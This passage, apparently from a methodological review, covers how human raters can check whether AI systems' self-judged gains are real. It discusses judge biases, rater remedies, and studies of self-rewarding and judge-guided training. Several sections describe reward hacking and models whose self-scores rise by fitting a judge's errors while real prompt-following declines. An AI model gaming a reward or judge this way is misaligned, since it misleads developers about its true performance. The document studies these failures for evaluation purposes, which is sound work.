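In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the study's main conclusion. They found major bugs in the study's code that they think may explain much of the result. The bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. After correcting one of the experiments, Chandna and colleagues found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

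The original figures are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. They are still relevant to self-judged gains, because the raters made real mistakes regardless of what produced the outputs, and a loop with a weak judge can also be prone to reward hacking. At most, the study is an example of human raters missing such a problem under time pressure, and it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

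These results mean that two of the remedies need extra care. A quotation from an output proves only that the output contains those words, so for a constraint such as "use only facts from the attached report", the rater has to quote the report. Expert raters help only if they have a method that can find the error. The programmers were experienced, but many relied on a few simple tests that the incorrect programs passed.

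### Biases shared with the judge

If raters and the judge favour the same irrelevant feature, the judge–human gap can be small even when the gain is false. Suppose two systems satisfy constraints equally well, but the new one writes more confidently. The judge chooses the new system in 65% of decided pairs and the raters choose it in 62%. The gap is only 3 points, so the tester would conclude that the gain is real and that the judge measures it about right. More raters would narrow the interval around 62% without moving it towards 50%.

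Testers can detect this error by using constraints that code can check. If raters choose the new system in 62% of pairs on those constraints while code checks show no difference, the raters are overrating it. The tester should hide the code's results from raters on a random part of the sample, because raters who see the word count will not show how they judge without it. A bias on these constraints suggests a similar bias on constraints about meaning, though its size may differ.

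#### Do people react to the same cues?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested whether people respond to surface changes that affect model judges. For example, they added a note saying that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Other notes described the author as an extremist, pointed out missing citations, or said that no human had reviewed the text. The table gives the average change in the score from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, on a 1-to-10 scale.

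For the human test, three computer science graduates compared 250 pairs for each kind of change. Each pair contained an answer with and without the change. The raters scored the difference on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality.

| Kind of change | Judge's score change for the unfavourable version | Human rating of overall quality (3 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers' opinions | −1.56 | 2.97 |
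| Author's social identity | −0.94 | 2.98 |
| Missing or added citations | −0.79 | 2.96 |
| Claims about revision | −0.57 | 2.99 |

All the human averages were well within the 0.30-point margin that the researchers had chosen in advance to count as no change. In a separate test, raters also found little difference in quality after a model changed an answer's length or emotional tone, with averages of 2.94 and 2.97. The judge's score fell by 0.60 for the shortened answers but hardly changed for the emotional ones.

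This is good evidence that people do not share all of a judge's biases, but the people had an easier task. They saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer was otherwise the same, while the judge scored one version at a time. Xu and colleagues also do not say whether the human test used favourable notes, unfavourable ones or both. If it used both, opposite reactions could have cancelled out in the average.

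The notes also differ from what a loop usually produces. A rater can ignore a claim about other reviewers, but confidence and tidy structure are part of the text itself, and people reacted to confidence in the tone experiment by Hosking and colleagues. A tester can therefore expect raters to correct some of a judge's biases, but should not assume they correct all of them.

Raters who ask a chatbot for the answer can also bring a model judge's biases into their ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 20 programmers, gave them practice tasks, and kept ten. They dismissed some for careless tests and others for submitting evaluations that looked as if ChatGPT had written them. They also disabled copying in the program that raters used.

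### Choosing a remedy

Hosking and colleagues paid raters twice as much to check a pair against a list of errors as to give it overall scores. At those rates, having three raters judge 300 pairs would cost £540 with the error list and £270 with overall scores, before fees. The programmers in the RLHF study earned up to $9 for each correct judgement of a single program, so experts are best kept for constraints that need their knowledge.

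| Problem | How it shows | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters overlook constraints | They fail trick pairs or disagree on single constraints | A checklist, with three raters per constraint | About twice the pay per pair, and three times as many ratings |
| Raters misjudge counts or lengths | Their labels differ from the code's | Counts or highlights beside each output | Writing and testing the code |
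| Raters tick boxes without reading | They cannot point to the relevant words | A quotation for each constraint on content | Extra time for each label |
| Raters run out of time | Their verdicts change when the limit is removed | More time, or shorter tasks | Pay rises with time |
| Raters lack the necessary knowledge | Experts reverse their verdicts on a random sample | Expert raters for those constraints | Higher pay, and recruits lost in screening |

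A pilot can show which remedy is worth using. For example, the tester can give the same 30 pairs to two groups of raters, one with the normal time limit and one without it. If the two groups' labels hardly differ, more time would not help much.

### When the judge is right and the raters are wrong

When human raters and the judge disagree, the tester should side with the judge if anyone can check the reason for its verdict. If raters pass an 84-word description with an 80-word limit, code can show that they are wrong. If the judge fails a text for mentioning a banned product, the tester can search the text for the name.

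For constraints on meaning, the tester needs an expert who has enough time and does not know which verdict came from the judge. The tester should not side with the judge just because it is a stronger model or because other judges agree with it, since judges from different model families can share errors. Some disagreements come from an unclear constraint, such as when an instruction asks for a price and the output says "from £20". The tester should write a rule for such cases and apply it to every pair.

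Checking only the disagreements would bias the result, because every correction would move the human verdicts towards the judge's. In the earlier example, the raters chose the new system in 72 of the 120 decided pairs. The judge disagreed with them on 6 of those 72 and on 24 of the other 48. If an expert sided with the judge in 2 of the 6 and 10 of the 24, the corrected human total for the new system would be 72 − 2 + 10 = 80. Its human win rate would rise from 60% to 67%, and the gap between the human and judge win rates would fall from 15 points to about 8.

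The expert then checks the 90 pairs on which the judge and raters agreed, and finds that the old system was better in 8 of the 66 they had both awarded to the new one. The new system's corrected total falls back to 72 wins, its win rate to 60%, and the gap returns to 15 points. A tester who cannot have the expert check every pair should send a random sample of both agreements and disagreements, and publish the original verdicts with the corrected ones.

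## What human tests of self-judged gains have found

Human raters have confirmed some self-judged gains but rejected others. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, human grades stopped improving while the in-loop judge's scores kept rising. In Chen and Pan's test, raters preferred the original image model to the version with the higher score. Raters favoured the optimised systems in two other tests, one of picture refinement and one of text training, but they weren't asked directly which output followed the instruction better.

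### Self-rewarding training

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of training well known. The model wrote several answers to each instruction and scored them itself. Training then made its highest-scoring answers more likely and its lowest-scoring ones less likely. The updated model wrote and scored the answers for the next round, so both the writing and the scoring changed between rounds.

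The researchers themselves compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The self-rewarding model's lead over a conventionally trained baseline grew with each round of training, as it did when GPT-4 was the judge.

This is reasonable evidence that people liked the answers better, though a win rate from 50 pairs can be off by up to 14 points either way. It is weaker evidence about instruction-following because raters chose the better answer overall. The answers also grew longer from round to round, and a longer answer can win without satisfying more constraints.

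Later researchers separated the roles this design had combined. In *SRUM*, Jin and colleagues recorded the model's judgments of its own pictures before training, so the judge could not change during training. Chen and Pan compared a judge that changed with one that did not, and asked raters separately about prompt-following and picture quality.

### A gain that people rejected

Chen and Pan trained a model by having it reward its own pictures for matching the prompt. The scores it gave itself rose while its GenEval results fell. The human study tested whether people could see this decline in the pictures.

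Chen and Pan drew 100 prompts at random, half from GenEval and half from DPG-Bench. For each prompt, raters compared a picture from the original model with one from the trained model. Both pictures started from the same random noise, so neither model got a better starting point by chance. For each type of judge, Chen and Pan used the training run with the median GenEval score out of five.

Four people from outside the project rated the pictures without knowing the research question or which system had made each picture. In the trick pairs, one picture came from an unrelated prompt. Chen and Pan had set a pass mark of 80% in advance, and they discarded all the answers from one rater who fell below it. The other three passed 87 of their 90 trick pairs.

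Raters said which picture matched the prompt better and which was better rendered regardless of the prompt. They could answer "cannot tell" to either question.

| Judge during training | Question | Original model chosen, ties left out | 95% interval | Ties | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Match with the prompt | 67.9% | 58.8–76.5% | 18% | 0.52 |
| Frozen | Visual quality | 54.0% | 47.0–61.0% | 34% | 0.28 |
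| Shared with the generator | Match with the prompt | 74.1% | 65.7–82.2% | 15% | 0.58 |
| Shared with the generator | Visual quality | 57.1% | 49.8–64.4% | 30% | 0.31 |

These percentages count individual judgements. By majority vote, the original model won 70 prompts and lost 24 in the comparison with the frozen judge (74% of decided prompts), and won 78 and lost 18 in the comparison with the shared one (81%). These figures are higher than those in the table because a majority vote cancels some individual errors.

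The model's own score had therefore risen because its pictures fitted the judge's errors, even when the judge's weights had stayed fixed.

#### Why two questions made the result readable

If raters had only said which picture they preferred, a win for the original model could have meant that training had made the pictures uglier. A single question could also have hidden the loss if training had made the pictures less accurate but more attractive, because the two effects might have cancelled out.

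When raters answer separate questions, the loss is mainly in prompt-following. For the shared judge, the intervals for the two questions do not overlap. Two other answers support this reading. Raters saw no distortion in either picture in 87% of judgements with the frozen judge and 84% with the shared one. When they said the trained model's picture matched the prompt less well, they most often cited an action or pose (41% of those judgements with the frozen judge), a spatial relation (33%) or the scene (29%). They cited the wrong kind of object in 11%.

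The result does not prove that quality stayed the same. Raters agreed much less about quality than about prompt-following, and inconsistent answers pull a win rate towards 50%, so the test could have missed a moderate loss of quality. The 57.1% could also be inflated, because the same people answered both questions, and a rater who has just noticed a missing object may think less of the whole picture.

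The difference was larger in human ratings than on GenEval. With the frozen judge, the original model led by 29 points in human ratings, counting ties as neither wins nor losses, while the GenEval score had fallen by 7.6 points. Both figures can be right because GenEval focuses on objects, while many of the errors that raters reported concerned actions and scenes. Raters can also prefer one of two pictures that both pass or both fail GenEval.

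#### What remains uncertain

Raters saw pictures from only one training run for each type of judge. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for differences between runs. GenEval scores fell across the runs as a group, so the direction of the result is probably reliable, but its exact size is uncertain.

The study also cannot confirm that a shared judge does more damage than a frozen one. The original model's win rate was 6 points higher against the version trained with the shared judge than against the one trained with the frozen judge, but the intervals overlap widely and raters never compared the two trained models directly. The evidence that a shared judge does more damage comes from the automatic tests.

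### A repaired system that people preferred

Chen and Pan used the same raters and questions to test their remedy, a system that combines a locked judge with occasional outside scores. In the rival system, a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, assessed every picture during training, with no self-judgement.

The repaired system had scored 4.2 points higher on GenEval. Raters chose its pictures in 61.1% of decided judgements on prompt-following, with an interval of 51.7% to 70.3%. By majority vote, it won on 58 prompts and lost on 34. On quality, it won 53.1%, close to even.

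This supports a real advantage in instruction-following over another trained system. Raters did not compare the repaired system with the original model, so the evidence that it also improved on the original comes only from the benchmarks.

### Refining a picture with a critic

*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge that works during image generation. After each draft, a small Gemini model scores the picture and proposes a correction. It can continue editing, go back one step, start again or stop. In one example, the prompt is for a mouse hidden by a key, but the first draft shows the mouse holding the key. The model proposes moving the mouse behind the key, and repeats this until only a little of the mouse is visible.

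The rival method generated the same number of pictures independently and used the same Gemini model to choose the best. Because both methods had the same in-loop judge, the comparison shows whether revision works better than selection.

The main benchmark was ConceptMix, which ConceptMix++ builds on. Its prompts combine several concepts, such as objects, shapes, sizes and styles, and a prompt counts as solved only if every concept in the picture is right. With Qwen-Image as the generator, the solve rate on the hardest prompts was 49.6% using selection and 66.5% using a mixture of revision and selection. The evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a different model from the critic but came from the same family.

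Tests with different critics suggest that having a critic and evaluator from the same model family explains little of this. On a subset of prompts, the method scored 69.7% with the usual Gemini critic and 66.3% with a Qwen critic. It scored highest, at 74.0%, with Gemini Pro, apparently the same model as the evaluator, but this was only 1.7 points higher than with GPT-5.

#### The human preference

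The human study used 150 prompts and 75 participants, and three people judged each pair of pictures. Participants first answered yes-or-no questions about every concept in both pictures. They then saw the prompt again and chose the picture they preferred. They chose the refined picture 58.7% of the time.

The paper gives no confidence interval for this figure. The interval would be about ±8 points if the three people who judged a pair had always agreed, and about ±5 if their choices had been independent. Even the wider interval excludes 50%, though only barely.

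Is 58.7% what the benchmark gain should have produced? Weighted to match the mix of prompts in the human study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solve rates are about 53% for selection and 70% for refinement. When a picture either passes or fails, the difference between two pass rates equals wins minus losses as a share of all pairs. If participants had followed the pass-or-fail result and split evenly on the remaining pairs, then:

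expected preference = 50% + ½ × 17 points ≈ 58.5%

The human result is therefore consistent with the full benchmark gain, but it does not confirm the size of that gain. With the wider interval, the same arithmetic allows a gain of anywhere from about 2 to 33 points. The arithmetic also assumes that looks favoured neither method. The checklist had just drawn participants' attention to the constraints, but the final question asked only for a preference, so looks could still have affected their answers.

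The breakdown by difficulty is less reliable. For prompts with six concepts, the published shares for the two methods add up to 112%.

#### What the solve rates measure

Participants in the human study marked 91.0% of the individual concepts as correct, and marked every concept as correct in 55.7% of the pictures. These solve rates combine the pictures from both methods, so they do not show which method did better.

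The combined figure of 55.7% is compatible with very different gains. It could mean that people found 47% of the selected pictures and 64% of the refined ones fully correct, a gain of 17 points, or that the rates were 53% and 58%, a gain of only 5 points. Jaiswal and colleagues could have calculated the two rates separately, because participants had marked every concept in every picture.

The participants all agreed on every question for 37.3% of the pictures from refinement and 33.3% of those from selection. These figures don't supply the missing comparison, because the participants could have agreed that a picture was wrong.

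In a smaller experiment, people judged whether each scene was solved. The system had to remove the objects from a scene one at a time without leaving traces such as stray shadows, and a scene counted only if people accepted every step. Refinement solved 43 of 56 scenes and selection solved 36. The seven-scene difference is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many scenes both methods solved. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if refinement solved every scene that selection did and seven more, but it would remain plausible if refinement solved ten scenes that selection missed and failed on three that selection solved.

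### Training a text model with rubrics and code

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a training reward with three parts. GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt before training, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B marks responses against each criterion. The same Qwen model also gives an overall score from 0 to 10. Small programs check any constraints that code can check.

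The human test compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before and after this training on 150 prompts, 50 from each of three benchmarks of writing and general requests. Three non-expert annotators, recruited inside the organisation, saw the answers in random order without knowing which version wrote them. Four models that had not supplied the training reward also judged the same pairs, in both orders.

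| Verdict on the trained model | Majority of four models | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 95 | 76 |
| Tie | 35 | 61 |
| Loss | 20 | 13 |
| Win rate without ties | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Win rate with ties as half-wins | 75.0% | 71.0% |

People recorded fewer wins for the trained model than the judge models did (76 against 95), but also fewer losses. Among the pairs that each group decided, people favoured the trained model slightly more often than the judge models did. Across all pairs, including ties, the judge models' figure is 4 points higher because people called more pairs equal.

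The raw wins therefore don't show that the models exaggerated the gain by 13 percentage points. The human result is clearly positive, with an interval of roughly 77% to 91% when ties are excluded.

These four models were outside judges, so the 4 points do not measure the in-loop judge's error. One of them, a larger Qwen3.5 model, belongs to the in-loop judge's family. Counting ties as half-wins, it gave the trained model a win rate of 73.7%, compared with 70.0% to 72.7% from the other three, so any family bias was small.

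#### What the raters' question leaves out

Annotators chose the answer that better satisfied the prompt, considering instruction-following, completeness, coherence, factual accuracy, helpfulness and writing quality together. Because an answer could win on any of these, the result is evidence of a real improvement in general quality but does not show how much of it came from satisfying constraints.

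The same paper shows that scores for general quality can rise while scores for instruction-following fall. When Weng and colleagues trained the model with an existing reward model instead, its score on WritingBench, a benchmark of general writing, rose by 8.3 points while its IFEval score fell by 1.0. They also tested Rubicon-Preview, another group's model trained with rubrics, which scored 8.6 points higher than its base model on Arena-Hard but 2.7 points lower on IFEval. In either case, raters asked only for an overall judgment might have recorded just the improvement.

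Code-based checking fills part of this gap for the model in the human test. Its IFEval score rose from 57.1% to 69.2%, though some of that rise could come from practising similar requirements, because the training reward also included code checks. In a separate run without those checks, rewarded only by the rubric and the overall score, the same model reached 65.7%. That run's reward did not use the IFEval programs, and Weng and colleagues found no overlap between the training prompts and those in IFEval. Training on a judge's verdicts therefore produced a real gain of 8.6 points on checkable constraints.

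The judge was not reliable on every constraint, however. In another test, Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 answers each, chosen so that the answers differed in how many of the constraints that code can check they met. The answer with the highest reward met all of those constraints only 48.0% of the time when the reward left out the code checks, and 69.5% of the time when it included them.

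The human test covered only the weakest of the four models that Weng and colleagues trained. That model gained 12.1 points on IFEval, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, the strongest in its size class before training, gained 2.1. People might not notice so small a change. Weng and colleagues describe the human test as a diagnostic check, not a definitive evaluation.

### Agreement with the judge is a weaker test

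A developer may instead measure how often people agree with the in-loop judge. *Generation Navigator* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes pictures over several turns. After each picture, a model called the navigator decides whether to edit it, start again or stop. A reviewer model, Doubao-Seed1.5, criticises every picture, supplies the scores that train the navigator and chooses the final picture. Because the same judge guides training, revision and selection, high agreement with people might seem to validate all three.

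Agreement sets only a loose limit on the judge's error. The judge–human gap comes entirely from pairs on which the two disagree, so:

size of the judge–human gap ≤ 1 − agreement rate

Suppose a judge chooses the new system over the old one in 70% of comparisons, and people agree with the judge in 70% of those same comparisons. People may have chosen the new system in anywhere from 40% to 100% of them, so the same agreement rate is compatible with either a real gain or a clear loss.

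Agreement can also look high because one answer is much more common than the other. In Chen and Pan's human study, the panel of three outside scorers agreed with the raters' majority on 214 of 282 decided prompts, or 75.9%. But one system won most of the prompts in each of the three comparisons, so always choosing that system would have matched the majority on 206, or 73.0%. Chen and Pan take the panel's agreement as support for using the panel to measure quality. The correlation of 0.49 between the panel's margins and the human win rates across prompts is better support.

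The refinement study has a similar problem. Jaiswal and colleagues report 83.4% agreement between people and the language model and conclude that the model is reliable enough. But participants answered "yes" to 91.0% of the questions about the pictures, so if the 83.4% counts individual answers, a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with them more often.

Even high agreement on ordinary pictures may not carry over to pictures that a system has learned to make for that judge.

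Generation Navigator has stronger evidence than agreement could provide, because other models and methods scored its benchmarks. On T2I-ReasonBench, which tests image generation that requires reasoning, accuracy was 57.7% for the image generator alone and 79.1% for the full system. Liu and colleagues also replaced the reviewer at generation time with four other models, and accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 80.4%. They conclude that the navigator learned how to act rather than a particular reviewer's preferences.

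That conclusion is fair for the reviewer's role in criticising and choosing pictures. But all the variants still used a navigator trained on the original reviewer's scores, so replacing the reviewer does not remove the original's influence on training. Because the benchmarks used separate scorers, errors peculiar to the original reviewer are unlikely to explain the whole gain, but errors shared by several models still could. To test for shared errors, people would have to compare pictures from the generator alone with pictures from the full system.

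### Which tests are most informative

The table gives each result from the point of view of the optimised system. Except where noted, win rates leave out ties.

| Test | In-loop judge | Raters' question | Pairs and raters | Human result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The model itself, changing each round | Better answer overall | 50 pairs, 3 raters each | Lead grew with each round | Real gain in general preference |
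| Chen and Pan, frozen judge | The model's original weights | Match and quality separately | 100 pairs, 3 raters each | 32.1% on match, 46.0% on quality | Fit to the judge's errors |
| Chen and Pan, shared judge | The model itself, changing during training | Match and quality separately | 100 pairs, 3 raters each | 25.9% on match, 42.9% on quality | Fit to the judge's errors |
| Chen and Pan, repaired system | Locked self-judge with some outside scores | Match and quality separately | 100 pairs, 3 raters each | 61.1% on match, 53.1% on quality | Real advantage over a rival trained system |
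| Jaiswal and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preferred picture, after a checklist | 150 pairs, 3 raters each | 58.7%, no ties reported | Probably a real gain, of uncertain size |
| Weng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with code checks | Better answer overall | 150 pairs, 3 raters each | 85.4% | Real gain in general quality |

Chen and Pan's study is the only one in the table that can attribute a result to instruction-following, even though it used fewer pairs than Jaiswal and colleagues or Weng and colleagues. Chen and Pan asked raters about the match with the prompt separately, and for the two rejected gains they compared the trained model directly with its starting point. They also fixed the main question and the expected direction of each result before collecting any ratings.

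Jaiswal and colleagues nearly met the same standard. They could have calculated a separate solve rate for each method from answers they already had, which would have shown directly whether refined pictures satisfied more constraints.

None of these three recent studies gives the in-loop judge's own win rate on the pairs that people rated. They can show whether people also saw an improvement, but not how much the in-loop judge overstated it. The developer could add that figure with no more human work by running the judge on the same 100 or 150 pairs, with the same question.

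The largest gap is in text, where neither test in the table told raters to put constraints first. Singh and colleagues asked about constraints separately in their 30-pair study, but they compared two ways of giving instructions, not a system before and after optimisation. FOCUS put correctness before looks, but only for pictures. If Weng and colleagues had first asked raters which answer met more of the prompt's requirements, their test would have shown how many of the 76 human wins came from following instructions and how many from better writing.
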